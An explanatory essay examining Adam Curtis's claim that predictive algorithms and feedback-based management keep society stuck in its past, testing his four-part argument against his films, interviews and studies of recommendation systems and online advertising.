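# Adam Curtis's argument that predictive algorithms keep society in its past

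## Who Adam Curtis is, and his 2011 series on computers and stability

Adam Curtis is a British journalist who makes long films for the BBC, mostly out of archive footage, about power and the ideas that powerful people believe in. Since the early 2010s he has argued that computer systems which learn from records of past behaviour give people more of what they already had, and that leaders who lean on such systems keep society running without taking it anywhere new. The argument has four parts:

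1. The systems learn only from the past, because a record of what people have already done is all they have to learn from.
2. Their output shapes later behaviour. People respond to what the systems put in front of them, and the response goes into the next record.
3. They cannot conceive of what has not happened.
4. Leaders who rely on them manage, and offer no future.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A government can come to do nothing but manage without using computers, and a program can learn only from old records without anyone in power paying attention to it. Curtis also did not make all four claims at once, so it matters which ones he was making at a given time.

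### Curtis and his method

Curtis studied human sciences, then started a doctorate at Oxford and taught politics there. He left because he hated academia, he told the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist in *In Conversation with Adam Curtis, Part I* (2012). The BBC put him on *That's Life!*, a light magazine programme, where he made films about talking dogs. He says that job taught him the jokes and storytelling he later used in series on political subjects. *Pandora's Box* is about the post-war faith in scientific planning, *The Century of the Self* (2002) is about Freud's family and consumerism, and *The Power of Nightmares* (2004) is about politicians and fear. *Book to study Adam Curtis and political power* (2026), a notice from the University of Otago, announces a book about him by Brett Nicholls.

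In September 2011, Adam Curtis told the critic Chris Darke, "I'm not a documentary-maker. I'm a journalist." The interview, *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, shares its title with his series from that year. In it he also called himself a historian who borrows techniques from art and pop music. He digs through the BBC's archive for footage, cuts it to music and narrates it himself. A typical film tells a true story, and Curtis argues for an interpretation of it at the beginning and the end. The facts of the story can be right even when his interpretation is wrong, so a viewer has to check both. Like the sociologist Max Weber, he believes that ideas have consequences their originators did not intend, so he often traces a political mood back to a half-forgotten engineer or biologist.

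### Feedback and prediction

In 2011 Curtis was tracing the idea of feedback, in which information about a system's output returns to the system and changes what it does next. For example, someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. The sensor reads 18, so the switch turns the boiler on. The room warms, the reading passes 20, and the switch turns the boiler off. The temperature stays around 20 without anyone watching it. The thermostat stores no past readings and works toward a target that a person chose.

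Cybernetics is the study of control through feedback in machines, animals and organisations. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on American defence systems in the late 1940s and early 1950s. He then applied the same thinking to companies because he believed social systems were harder to understand and control than physical ones.

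A predictive algorithm, unlike a thermostat, finds patterns in recorded data and uses them to guess what a person or system will do next. For example, a bookshop might have a record of every sale, and a program might find that 40 per cent of the people who bought two particular novels also bought a third. When a new customer buys the first two, the program recommends the third. It could not recommend a book that isn't in its data. If the customer takes the advice, the sale joins the record and raises the count, so the system now involves feedback as well as prediction. A thermostat holds things steady because somebody fixed the target, whereas the bookshop's program tends towards repetition because its data is old. Curtis's later argument depends on predictive programs like this one, but his 2011 series is nearly all about systems that work like the thermostat.

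### The crowd, the economy, the ecosystem and the commune

*All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* aired on BBC Two in three hour-long parts between 23 May and 6 June 2011. The title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, who imagined computers and animals living together in harmony. In the trailer's captions, Curtis summarises his thesis that people dreamed systems in nature and capitalism could stabilise themselves through feedback, without politics or hierarchy, but that power never went away. Rick Poynor transcribed the trailer in Design Observer's *A Dream World Made by Machines* (2011).

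The first film uses an experiment by Loren Carpenter, a co-founder of the animation studio Pixar, at a 1991 computer graphics conference in Las Vegas. The conference's own record, SIGGRAPH (1994), puts the crowd at 5,000. Amy Goodchild writes in *subconscious consensus* that people found paddles on their seats, green on one side and red on the other, and saw matching squares light up on a screen when they raised them. Then Pong, an early table tennis video game, appeared, and each half of the hall discovered that it controlled one of the bats, with green moving it up and red moving it down.

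Theartsdesk's reviewer attributed the crowd's success to "some unknown intuition" (*All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace, BBC Two*). The inventors, Carpenter and Carpenter (1994), give a less mysterious explanation in *Alles Spiel*. If everyone on a side shows green, the bat goes too far, so a few people have to switch to red or lower their paddles. Everyone can see the bat and corrects its position, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature.

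Curtis uses the scene to illustrate what computer utopians came to believe, that individuals in a network will produce order with no one in charge. The Carpenters' notes support his argument more than he may have realised. They found that the goal had to be simple and that large crowds would not sit through many rules. Yes-or-no questions did not engage the audience unless people already cared about the subject and had something to compete over. The crowd controlled the bat in a game that someone else had chosen. The Carpenters also mention a worry that someone might use the system to control an excited crowd, and part of their reassurance is that they own the patent.

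Curtis then moves from the hall in Las Vegas to the American economy of the 1990s. The listing for the BBC's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* describes a dream that computers would keep global capitalism stable, without risk, boom or bust. The dream's chief believer in the film is Alan Greenspan, head of the US central bank and once a disciple of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest. Greenspan persuaded President Clinton to cut spending and leave reform to the markets, with computer networks supplying instant feedback. By 1996 he had doubts, because profits were rising without a rise in productivity. After a political outcry he decided that the new economy must contain gains his figures had missed. The Asian crisis followed in 1997, then a credit boom that Chinese lending helped to feed, and then the crash of 2008. Curtis concludes that people who expected the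 machines to free them from political control ended up as "helpless components" in a system they could not change.

Some viewers thought this let the guilty off. Bright Green's *machines of loving grace and their masters* (2011) argues that financial and governmental elites used the computers to do the damage, and that blaming the models risks excusing the people who wrote and misread them. This criticism is fair to Curtis's closing narration but less fair to the history he tells, which is full of named officials making choices.

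In the second film of *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace*, Curtis (2011) describes how the British ecologist Arthur Tansley took Freud's picture of the brain as an electrical machine, with bursts of energy moving through networks, and applied it to plants and animals. In his account, Tansley's "ecosystems" always tend to return to balance after a disturbance. The brothers Howard and Eugene Odum later simulated ecosystems with electronic circuits, and balance became the accepted view. But studies of wolves and elk then showed populations swinging wildly over long periods, and when George Van Dyne fed a mass of field data into a computer model of a whole ecosystem, the model did not settle into balance. Curtis infers that the balance had come from the engineering rather than from nature. The BBC's programme text for Curtis (2011), *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts*, calls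 this idea a "static machine theory of order".

Forrester also appears in the film, with a computer model of the whole world as a set of feedback loops linking population, resources and pollution. The model forecast collapse, and a successor became the basis for *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report for the Club of Rome think tank. Forrester concluded that growth should stop. Critics in the environmental movement replied that the model did not allow for people changing their values, and so protected the existing political order. A blog post, *The fallacy of the self-organising network* (2011), calls Curtis's treatment of Forrester unkind and incorrect, since systems theory is supposed to offer insight, not clairvoyance, and the model's projections had so far been reasonably accurate. But accuracy does not answer the critics Curtis was reporting, since a forecast can come true precisely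 because nobody changed course.

Curtis uses the communes to test the idea on people. In the 1960s and 1970s young Americans set up communities without leaders, often in geodesic domes, and thought of themselves as nodes in a network that would balance itself through feedback. The rules forbade formal power structures, so when strong personalities began to bully weaker ones, the weaker ones could not band together. The communes broke up within a few years. Curtis infers that a ban on hierarchy leaves existing power in place and removes the means of resisting it. Showing that the ban did the damage would require a comparison with communes that had leaders, so this is suggestive at most. He extends the point to the uprisings that people organised online from 2003 onwards, in countries such as Georgia and Ukraine, where the old corruption soon returned. In the closing narration, which The Marginalian's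 *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (2012) reproduces, he grants that networks are good at organising a rebellion but says that the network "offers no ideas as to what comes next".

### Which of the four claims Curtis was making

On the day the series began, Curtis said in an interview with the technology news site The Register (*Adam Curtis*) that he had always wanted to make a film about managerialism but that it was impossible, "because with managers nothing really happens". By managerialism he means the belief that those in charge should keep a system stable, not change society. He said the idea behind the manager's flipchart is that "you're nodes in a system". He became suspicious of the talk of connection because he had not noticed power disappearing. If anything, he thought, it had become more concentrated, and a theory with no place for power suited the powerful.

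That is a complaint about equilibrium and hidden power, so it belongs with the last of the four claims. Curtis made similar complaints in later interviews. He told Darke that British politicians from John Major onwards had given up promising to take people somewhere and offered only to manage the system as best they could. In *In Conversation with Adam Curtis, Part II*, he again spoke to Obrist (2012) and described cybernetics as part of a belief that "our aim shouldn't be to change the world, but to manage it". He saw the same static theory in the Occupy protesters' love of leaderless organisation.

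Curtis hardly mentions machines that learn from the past in any of this. When he talked about prediction to The Register, he meant that engineers could describe a system mathematically and work out how it would behave, as Forrester did. He didn't mean collecting a person's past choices to guess the next one. He was already complaining that culture repeated itself. He told Darke that the music of the day was "endlessly repeated", and he told Obrist about a twenty-year-old musician who admired Roxy Music, a band from the early 1970s that was itself reworking the past. He compared the period to the Soviet Union's years of stagnation under Brezhnev. But he blamed an elite shoring up a failing economic system and a general inability to imagine another one. He started using the term "static culture" and blaming computers for it later.

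In these interviews, Curtis comes closest to his later argument when he discusses elections, an example that involves no computers. He told Obrist that perhaps 80,000 undecided voters in marginal constituencies determine the result, and that parties use focus groups to find out what those voters think and then offer it back to them as a manifesto. If software replaced the focus groups, this would be close to the claim that a system based on people's existing wants cannot lead them beyond those wants. The environmentalists' objection to Forrester, that his model did not allow for a change of values, is also a faint early version of the claim about what has not happened.

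The 2011 series is partly in tension with what Curtis said later. In both of its main stories, records of the past expose the error. Greenspan was right to worry about his productivity figures, but he talked himself out of it. Van Dyne's field data contradicted the idea of a balanced ecosystem. In the second Obrist interview, Curtis criticizes Tansley for having no evidence. In the series, Curtis blames a theory of stability that people hold despite the data, whereas he later describes the data itself as the trap.

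### An objection from a systems scholar

Ray Ison, who works on systems thinking, wrote in *Adam Curtis* (July 2011) that if the films had been academic papers, he would have told Curtis to revise and resubmit them. He found the theme compelling but the scholarship "shoddy". In his view, Curtis's picture of cybernetics was out of date and his history of the ecosystem concept was fundamentally wrong. Tansley had offered the word partly as a mental device, a boundary that an observer draws around a piece of nature to study it. Later users forgot the observer and treated ecosystems as objects that exist whether or not anyone draws the boundary.

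This criticism seems right about Tansley. The historian Peder Anker appears in the film to support the link with Freud's networks of energy, but the claim that ecosystems always try to return to balance comes from Curtis's own narration. The best reply is that the series is about what people came to believe. Curtis told Obrist that his subject is less the science than the way simplified and often outdated theories turn into metaphors for society. He has support on that subject. Evolving Thoughts' *The mind of the ecological engineer* (2011) agreed that ecologists clearly tend to assume a natural equilibrium, and Ellison (2023) was still asking why ecologists and environmentalists hold to a "balance of nature". Ison's own history describes how a tool for thinking came to be treated as a fact, which arguably supports Curtis's conclusion better than the argument he made.

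Ison also complained that Curtis rarely makes clear what he would do instead. This complaint is harder to answer, and Curtis more or less concedes it. When Obrist asked whether he had a manifesto, Curtis said that he had none, that journalists should not have them, and that he could not predict the future.

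## Recommendation systems and "static culture", 2014 to 2018

In 2011 Curtis blamed a theory of stability for a society that had stopped changing. By early 2014 he was also blaming recommendation systems, the predictive algorithms that suggest what to play or buy next based on a user's past choices and those of similar users. He came to see these systems as a small model of how culture and politics worked.

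### A bit more of yesterday

Rob Pollard heard Curtis talk about "static culture" at the Latitude Festival and later interviewed him for the New Statesman, in *We don't read newspapers because the journalism is so boring* (2014). Curtis used the term for a culture that replays its past without adding to it, and compared it to a terminus where trains keep arriving and nothing leaves. He accepted that all culture feeds on what came before, but complained that musicians no longer made anything new from it. The band Savages, he said, were technically very good, but they dug up post-punk groups of around 1980 the way archaeologists dig up a tomb. Post-punk's cold sound had a purpose during the industrial collapse of the early 1980s, but he thought the revival had none.

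Curtis partly blamed technology. He said radio and iTunes play old music back to people, and Pandora and Amazon add "if you like this, you'll like that". He granted that Spotify's suggestions are quite accurate, but objected that this accuracy leaves a listener "constantly bombarded by a bit more of what you liked yesterday". Even a suggested song that came out last week keeps the listener in place, because it resembles the songs they already play.

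These are the first two of his four claims, that the systems learn only from the past and that their output shapes later behaviour. But in 2014 he treated software as only one of several causes of static culture. He also blamed self-consciousness, which doesn't depend on computers, arguing that musicians who know their influences too well can't forget themselves long enough to do anything radical. He made an exception for commercial pop, which he thought was in a healthy phase, and called Rihanna's "We Found Love" inventive. If recommendations keep taste from changing, they should have affected commercial pop too, since Rihanna's fans presumably used the same services as everyone else.

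### From shopping to politics

Curtis had already complained to Obrist about parties that take their policies from focus groups. When Pollard raised the subject, Curtis answered that it was the same thing as "if you like this, then you'll like that", and called it the market idea of democracy. He thought the method was "extremely appropriate" for finding out what people want to buy and what else they might like. He objected to its use in politics, culture and journalism, where he said everything becomes reinforcing, "like a feedback loop". One of his examples was his own employer, the BBC, which finds out which journalism works and makes more of it.

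Curtis doesn't spell out why a method that works for shampoo should fail for politics, but his other remarks suggest an answer. A shopper already wants the shampoo, so a good guess saves some time. A politician who hopes to change society has to persuade people who disagree with each other to want something they don't yet want, and a record of their present wants doesn't show what they might want once persuaded. Curtis's example, in The Register's *Hypernormalisation* (2016), was the American civil rights movement, which he said began when white middle-class young people found common cause with black activists. Software that introduces people to others like themselves would have been a poor way to bring those two groups together.

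This seems right, but the line between goods and culture is hard to draw. Curtis was complaining about Spotify, where a song is both. His remarks about Tony Blair also complicate the argument. Curtis's personal theory was that Blair felt imprisoned by focus groups and went to war in Iraq partly because he was fed up with them. If so, Blair did take the country somewhere new when he stopped listening to people's recorded wants, but he took it into a war. Curtis identifies something that focus groups leave out, but his argument gives no reason to trust a leader who ignores them.

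Curtis did not think that dropping focus groups would be enough to improve journalism. Journalists told him they could do much better work without them, but when he asked what they would do, they proposed the same old stories about bad bankers and terrible spies. He suspected that they were blaming focus groups to hide the fact that they had run out of ideas.

### The machine that runs on the past

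According to Huck's *Five things we learned from Adam Curtis in Berlin*, Curtis told audiences at the HAU theatre on 30 and 31 October 2015 that people are "software in a machine" that analyses past data to predict everything from the next financial crash to a favourite brand of shampoo. The point he emphasised most was that nobody inside a machine that runs on past data can imagine a new future.

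This third claim goes well beyond Spotify. In 2014 Curtis argued that the software could not offer people anything unlike what they had liked before, and in Berlin he added that people could not imagine it either. The Berlin claim depends on a further premise, that people draw their ideas mainly from what the machines show them, and he offered no evidence for it. A composer can listen to recommended songs and still write something unlike any of them. Curtis himself makes films from old footage and hopes they show people something new.

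Curtis's 166-minute film *HyperNormalisation* appeared on BBC iPlayer in October 2016. Scarth explains in *Adam Curtis' Spooky Carnival* (2019) that the title comes from the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak's work on the last years of the Soviet Union, when people lived with what they knew was a lie because they could not imagine an alternative. Curtis argues that the West has reached a similar point. He says politicians, financiers and technological utopians retreated from a complicated world into a simpler, fake one, and everyone else went along with it.

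Curtis argues that prediction helps keep the fake world steady. He describes Aladdin, a computer system built by the investment firm BlackRock, which helps manage about 7 per cent of the world's financial assets by searching the past for signs of what may happen next. He then tells how Donald Trump, whose casino had lost millions of dollars to a gambler named Akio Kashiwagi, hired a card counter to analyse Kashiwagi's habits. The resulting model showed how the casino could win the money back, and Kashiwagi lost 10 million dollars. Curtis says that gangsters killed him before he could pay. The model was right about the gambling but did not include the gangsters. The story illustrates well what past data leaves out, but it fits poorly with the idea that prediction keeps the world still, because the unexpected happened anyway and the casino went bankrupt.

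In the film, Curtis uses the chatbot Eliza to help explain why people might welcome predictive algorithms, although Eliza was not one itself, since it learned nothing from records of behaviour. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, wrote it in the 1960s, and its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements back into questions. Curtis told The Register that Weizenbaum invented it as a joke, and that everyone loved it because "what makes you secure is having yourself reflected back to you". It is doubtful that Weizenbaum meant it as a joke, since his paper presented Eliza as a program for studying communication between people and machines. Curtis thought Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, could now supply people with others like themselves, and that this made them more fragile and unsure what to do outside their bubble.

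Curtis extended these ideas to politics through the Occupy movement, whose activists camped near the financial centres of New York and London in 2011. He went to some of the meetings and admired the slogan about the 99 per cent and the 1 per cent, but thought the movement had wasted wide public sympathy. The activists had gathered through social media and then tried to run themselves like a network, without leaders, waving their hands to agree or disagree. Curtis had argued in 2011 that networks can organise a rebellion but offer no idea of what comes next, and he applied this argument to both Occupy and the crowds in Cairo's Tahrir Square.

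However, Occupy is a weak example of a society trapped by its data, because no algorithm was showing the assemblies what they had wanted before. By Curtis's own account, they failed because they believed that feedback among equals would produce a new order, the same mistake he had found in the communes in 2011. He conflates two arguments by using "feedback" for both leaderless meetings and Spotify suggestions.

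Curtis gave the clearest version of this argument in February 2018, when he spoke to the radio station of the Museo Reina Sofía in Madrid for *Dancing and cibernetics*. He said machines are brilliant at reading what a person did yesterday, finding that millions of others did something similar, and supplying more of it tomorrow. In his view, they "make you live with the ghost of your own past" and cannot imagine a future for anyone. He said that to challenge power, people need an idea that can inspire millions, including people they dislike, and some kind of hierarchy to carry it out.

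### When a recommendation system narrows taste

How far such a system traps anyone depends on its design. Suppose a listener's plays are 60 per cent folk and 40 per cent jazz, and the listener plays whatever the service shows. The service sets the next mix by squaring each genre's share. Folk scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and jazz scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so folk gets 0.36 out of 0.52, or 69 per cent. Repeating the process raises folk to 84 per cent and then to 96. After three rounds, jazz makes up only 4 per cent of the mix, though the listener still likes it.

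If the service instead shows each genre in proportion to its share of the listener's plays, it shows 60 per cent folk, the listener plays 60 per cent folk, and the mix stays the same. It is static in Curtis's sense, without getting narrower.

Now suppose the service sets aside a tenth of its slots for techno, which the listener has never heard, and divides the rest by share. The mix becomes 54 per cent folk, 36 per cent jazz and 10 per cent techno, so techno enters the listener's record. Whether this new taste lasts depends on the weighting. If the service goes back to squaring the shares, techno gets only about 2 per cent of the next round.

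The example also shows a difference, which Curtis overlooks, between music that is new to one listener and music that is new to everyone. Techno is new to this listener, but the service can offer it only because musicians have made it and other people have played it. His point about "millions of others" therefore also counts against his argument, since other people's pasts can lead a listener to something new. The service still cannot offer a genre that nobody has invented.

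### What researchers have measured

Real listeners skip songs and search for others, so the size of the effect has to be measured. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied more than 100 million users over 28 days in July 2019. They placed every song in a mathematical space, with songs that often share a playlist close together, and measured how widely each user's listening was spread. The vast majority of users chose more varied songs for themselves than the service chose for them. Users whose listening broadened over a year tended to move away from the service's selections and towards their own playlists.

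This is roughly the pattern Curtis would expect, but it doesn't show that recommendations narrow anyone's taste. Anderson and colleagues point out that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want a change. The service's selections also included playlists compiled by human editors. Spotify has a commercial reason to avoid narrowing its users' tastes. Among users who played similar numbers of songs, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave.

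Experiments are better at separating the effect of recommendations from users' existing habits. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues randomly gave some Spotify users personalised podcast recommendations and others non-personalised ones. Personalisation narrowed each person's listening, as Curtis said, but it also made people's listening less alike, so the culture as a whole became more varied. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) supports Curtis less, reporting that people who took up Spotify listened to a wider range of music.

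The systems have improved since then. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the initial recommendation system, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improved system shifted recommendations away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones, and the least popular half of the catalogue barely gained. A standard measure of concentration fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays, and subscribers watched 1.2 per cent more distinct titles.

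All of the researchers worked for Netflix. They compared a newer recommendation system with an older one, so the experiment cannot show what people would watch without a recommendation system. It is still strong evidence against the idea that better prediction must mean more repetition. The result for the least popular titles supports Curtis's argument more. A strange new work starts with no data, and Aridor and colleagues explain that such systems recommend popular titles when they have too little data about the others.

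Sixty days is also a short time to observe a feedback loop, and researchers use simulations to study longer periods. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started from Amazon data and repeatedly retrained recommendation systems on simulated purchases. Individuals bought a wider range of items, but overall demand became concentrated on a few popular ones. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that when users' reliance on recommendations stays fixed, each user's choices become less varied over time with every system and dataset tested. The second result resembles Curtis's argument, although simulated shoppers behave as their programmers assume real ones would.

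None of this work quite measures static culture, because a viewer who watches ten different remakes would count as having varied tastes. To test Curtis's complaint about Savages, researchers would have to measure whether artists are making new kinds of work, and whether recommendations affect that.

### Did Curtis overlook change?

Huck reports that Mark Fisher, a cultural theorist with his own account of a culture haunted by its past, challenged Curtis on stage in Berlin. Fisher suggested that Curtis's love of a controversial story perhaps stopped him from acknowledging recent developments, such as changes in student organisation and the election of Jeremy Corbyn, a left-wing outsider, as Labour leader only weeks earlier. Later events strengthened Fisher's case. The White Review's *On Adam Curtis* (2021) points out that new members made Labour the largest party in Europe, and that its vote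 share rose by nearly ten points in the 2017 election on a manifesto for transforming the country. Curtis's 2021 series does not mention Corbyn.

Curtis could answer that Corbyn lost in 2019, or that his programme revived an older socialism. He had already told Pollard that the left was stuck with nostalgia for the radicalism of the past. But if he can call any movement that fails static and any movement with precedents a replay, his thesis is very hard to refute. He would do better to concede the example and limit his claim to most politicians. He needs that narrower claim because he opens *HyperNormalisation* by listing Trump, Brexit and waves of refugees, then concludes within two minutes that "nothing ever changes". He probably means that events keep happening while nobody offers a direction. Corbyn did offer one, so Scarth is right to question the phrase "no one has any vision".

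In a 2015 openDemocracy article quoted in The White Review, Dan Hancox objected that Curtis portrays ordinary people as "without agency or distinction". The listener in the example above, who plays whatever appears, fits that description, but many of the Spotify users whose tastes broadened did so by choosing more of the music themselves.

Curtis's work leaves people some agency. *Archive Rushes* (Deamer, 2018) reads *HyperNormalisation* as a story of collusion, in which power relies on people's own desire for certainty and sameness. This implies that people choose to collude and could choose otherwise. Curtis also thought voters could refuse what was on offer. In *Adam Curtis on power in a post-truth world* (Gorton, 2016), he said that people who are given a big button with an obscenity on it will press it. But this agency is limited, because rejecting a future doesn't give people the means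 to make a different one.

His 2021 series partly answered the objection. A review in Overland, an Australian magazine, found that "for once" he acknowledged the power of collective action. Even so, he ended the story of Julia Grant, a trans woman whose transition the BBC filmed, by saying that she "ended up alone". The White Review's critic, who is also trans, knew that Grant had gone on to set up a bar in Manchester's gay village, where the critic first found a trans community.

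## Government by data, and Curtis's doubts in 2021 that prediction works

Curtis released his next series, *Can't Get You Out of My Head*, on 11 February 2021. Its six films last about eight hours and tell a history of individualism through people who tried to change their societies, such as Mao Zedong's wife Jiang Qing and the Black Panther Afeni Shakur. In interviews about the series, Curtis said that those in power use data about the past to keep the world from changing. He also said that technology companies may not be able to predict people nearly as well as everyone thinks, which is hard to reconcile with his first claim.

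### A ghost story for governments

Curtis made the first argument on a podcast with the political theorist David Runciman. According to the producers' notes for Talking Politics, he compared the internet to a ghost story because the internet always works from past patterns. It can't predict anything that hasn't happened before, so people who manage society with it make the world static and repeatable. In his account, the resulting stability is fake and blinds the people in charge. The notes list the collapse of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis and Trump among the things they failed to anticipate.

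Curtis had used the image of a ghost before, in Madrid in 2018, when he said machines make people live with their own past. His example then was someone choosing songs, and in 2021 he extended the argument to the government.

Curtis's main example was Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until November 2020. In Prospect's *How Adam Curtis gets into your head* (2021), Curtis says people like Cummings believe that a machine with enough data can find the pattern underlying society. He objects that nobody can tell such a machine "where we want to go", so it only keeps things stable.

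Taken literally, this is wrong, because someone has to choose what a predictive program predicts, and that choice reflects a goal. A health ministry that asks which patients will be back in hospital within a month has already decided that return visits matter. Curtis makes a better version of the argument in Brooks's interview *What Does The Future Hold?*, where he complains that believers in data never ask who designed the system and in whose interest. A few people choose the goal early on, and everyone else comes to treat it as a technical detail.

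Cummings is also an awkward example because he did want to change the country. He had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, and Curtis told Brooks that he had time for Cummings, who at least had ideas, however "bonkers". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) argues that the pandemic gave Cummings his chance to remake the British state around data and that he wasted it. Curtis blamed the tools as well. New Statesman's *The Big Tech Backlash* (2021) lists an interview with him under a headline calling Big Tech and Big Data "completely useless in this crisis". That is probably too strong, but a program trained on ordinary years would have had little relevant data for the spring of 2020, when millions of people stopped commuting almost overnight.

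The three shocks are not equally good evidence for Curtis's argument. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, before most people had heard of the internet, so the failure to foresee it had other causes. The financial crisis fits his argument much better, since banks had estimated their risks from decades in which American house prices had rarely fallen across the whole country. The forecaster Nate Silver used polls and past elections to give Trump nearly three chances in ten of winning, which many people mistook for a prediction that he would lose. Every kind of ruler gets surprised, so Curtis would need to show that rulers who rely on data get surprised more often.

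The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a narrower argument than Curtis, with a better example. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from what people typed into the search engine, and Gigerenzer told The Spectator that it failed because the future is not like the past. He said that anyone using big data is fine-tuning the past and is "hopelessly lost if the future is different". This supports Curtis's claim that the systems learn only from the past, but Gigerenzer concludes only that humans should stay in charge. The Spectator mentions that Cummings quotes Gigerenzer approvingly, so someone can know this objection and still be enthusiastic about government by data.

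Curtis's own account of how politicians became managers is a bigger problem for his argument, because computers play hardly any part in it. He told TIME about the political scientist Peter Mair, who argued that by the early 1990s people had become too individualistic to join parties and trade unions. Politicians lost the collective power they had used to challenge banks and other unelected powers, so they switched sides and managed the public on those powers' behalf. If Mair is right, the data systems arrived after politicians had given up, and scrapping them would not bring back a vision of the future.

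### Horst Herold's police computer

BFI's *Culture is a smokescreen* (2021) names Horst Herold among the characters in the series. Herold became president of West Germany's federal criminal police in 1971, when the Red Army Faction, a far-left group, was beginning its campaign of violence. He was devoted to cybernetics and wanted the police to regulate themselves through feedback, like the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed.

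Herold connected police stations across the country to a shared information system. He also invented the dragnet search, in which police use computers to sift large sets of records for people who fit a profile. He reportedly told a parliamentary committee that prevention would mean "reaching the crime scene ahead of the criminal".

In September 1977 the Red Army Faction kidnapped Hanns-Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' confederation. Herold oversaw the most extensive dragnet search the country had seen, but he could not find where the group was holding Schleyer, and they murdered their hostage in October. Herold's reputation suffered, and the interior minister forced him to retire in 1981, although the federal police later honoured him as a visionary. Because he was a target himself, he spent almost thirty-five years in a house inside an army barracks and called himself the group's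 last captive.

Herold's failed search is weak evidence against prediction, because it was a single case and he was looking for a hidden man, not guessing what people would do next. We learn more from what he wanted the computer for. He hoped that scientific evidence would eventually make witnesses and even judges unnecessary, and that society would settle into a permanent balance. In 1979 the essayist Hans Magnus Enzensberger accused him of planning a society free of disturbance. Curtis says something similar about the cyberneticians in his 2011 series.

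But Herold also wanted things to change. He thought the law lagged behind society, and he wanted police data to reveal the conditions that produced crime so that legislators could keep adapting. He believed this would make the state more democratic. Herold had a definite idea of the future, although Curtis says such systems offer none. Arguably, the problem with Herold's idea was that a policeman had designed it and nobody had voted for it.

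### Adverts for people who were already buying

Curtis's second position shows in his treatment of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users and worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. Many of Trump's opponents believed that it had manipulated people into voting for him. TIME's interviewer noted that the series brings up the company mainly to show that it had less influence than it claimed, and that it used a model common across the advertising industry. Curtis told the BFI that opponents of Trump and Brexit were retreating into conspiracy theories about Cambridge Analytica and Vladimir Putin when they should have been offering voters an alternative. That is harsh, since the company did have the data, though the claim that it used the data to change votes is weaker.

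When TIME pointed out that Google and Facebook owe their value to the same kind of advertising, Curtis agreed, and told a story that he had cut from the films because it was too complicated. An economist at eBay persuaded the marketing department to stop advertising on Google across a third of North America for three months. The department expected a disaster, but sales stayed exactly the same, even after another three months. The economist compared Google to someone who hands out leaflets for a pizzeria in its own lobby, where everyone who takes one buys a pizza because they had already come in to do so.

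The economist was Steven Tadelis. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes a series of experiments. The first concerned the adverts people saw when they searched for the word "eBay". Consultants had told the company that each dollar it spent on these adverts brought in at least $12.28. During a dispute over prices, eBay stopped buying them on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines, and the visitors arrived through the free link instead.

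Then the team switched off eBay's other search adverts on Google, for words like "shoes", in about a third of the United States, and compared sales there with sales where the adverts were still running. The difference was tiny. They estimated that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent on the adverts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a loss of 3 cents to a loss of $1.24.

Curtis is broadly right, but he seems to have merged the two tests, which would explain his second three months. He also leaves out Blake and colleagues' finding that new and infrequent customers bought more when they saw the adverts for ordinary words. Most of eBay's money, though, went on adverts shown to frequent customers, who bought the same amount whether or not they saw them.

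The experiment also doesn't support Curtis's doubts about prediction. He told TIME that people in advertising were starting to doubt whether Google could predict how individuals behave, and told Brooks that its precise targeting might be "a bit of a con". But if the adverts reached people who were about to buy, the targeting was accurate. Suppose one person in a hundred will buy running shoes this month, and a program picks out 1,000 people, of whom 100 buy a pair after seeing an advert. The program has found buyers at ten times the normal rate, so it has predicted well, even if 98 of them would have bought the shoes anyway and the advert sold only two extra pairs. Curtis himself says "you're just targeting somebody with something they're already going to buy", but doesn't seem to notice that this counts in favour of the prediction.

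Targeted adverts on social media show much the same gap. Economists at Facebook ran fifteen experiments in which some people saw an advert and a comparable group didn't. One large retailer's advert had seemed to produce one sale for every 1,490 showings, but the true figure was one for every 14,300. In seven of the fifteen experiments, the advert's effect was too small to tell from zero.

This counts against the second of Curtis's four claims, that the systems' output shapes later behaviour, at least for advertising. Recommendations may have more influence, since the Spotify experiment found that personalised podcast suggestions did change what people played. This may be because people can play a suggested podcast without paying, whereas adverts are meant to get them to spend money.

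### Whether the two positions conflict

In the CounterPunch magazine interview *Can't Get You Out of My Head*, Robert Niemi, a professor of English, suggested to Curtis that the new series contradicted his earlier ones. Curtis more or less agreed, saying, "I don't have any consistency." He said that the fear that social media manipulates people had become "overblown hysteria", that this was different from what he had said before, and that he was a journalist who changed his mind as he found things out.

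Curtis's answer is honest, and his willingness to change his mind in response to evidence is good, but he doesn't say which parts of his old argument he still holds. He had clearly not dropped it, because in the same weeks he was telling interviewers about a world frozen by data.

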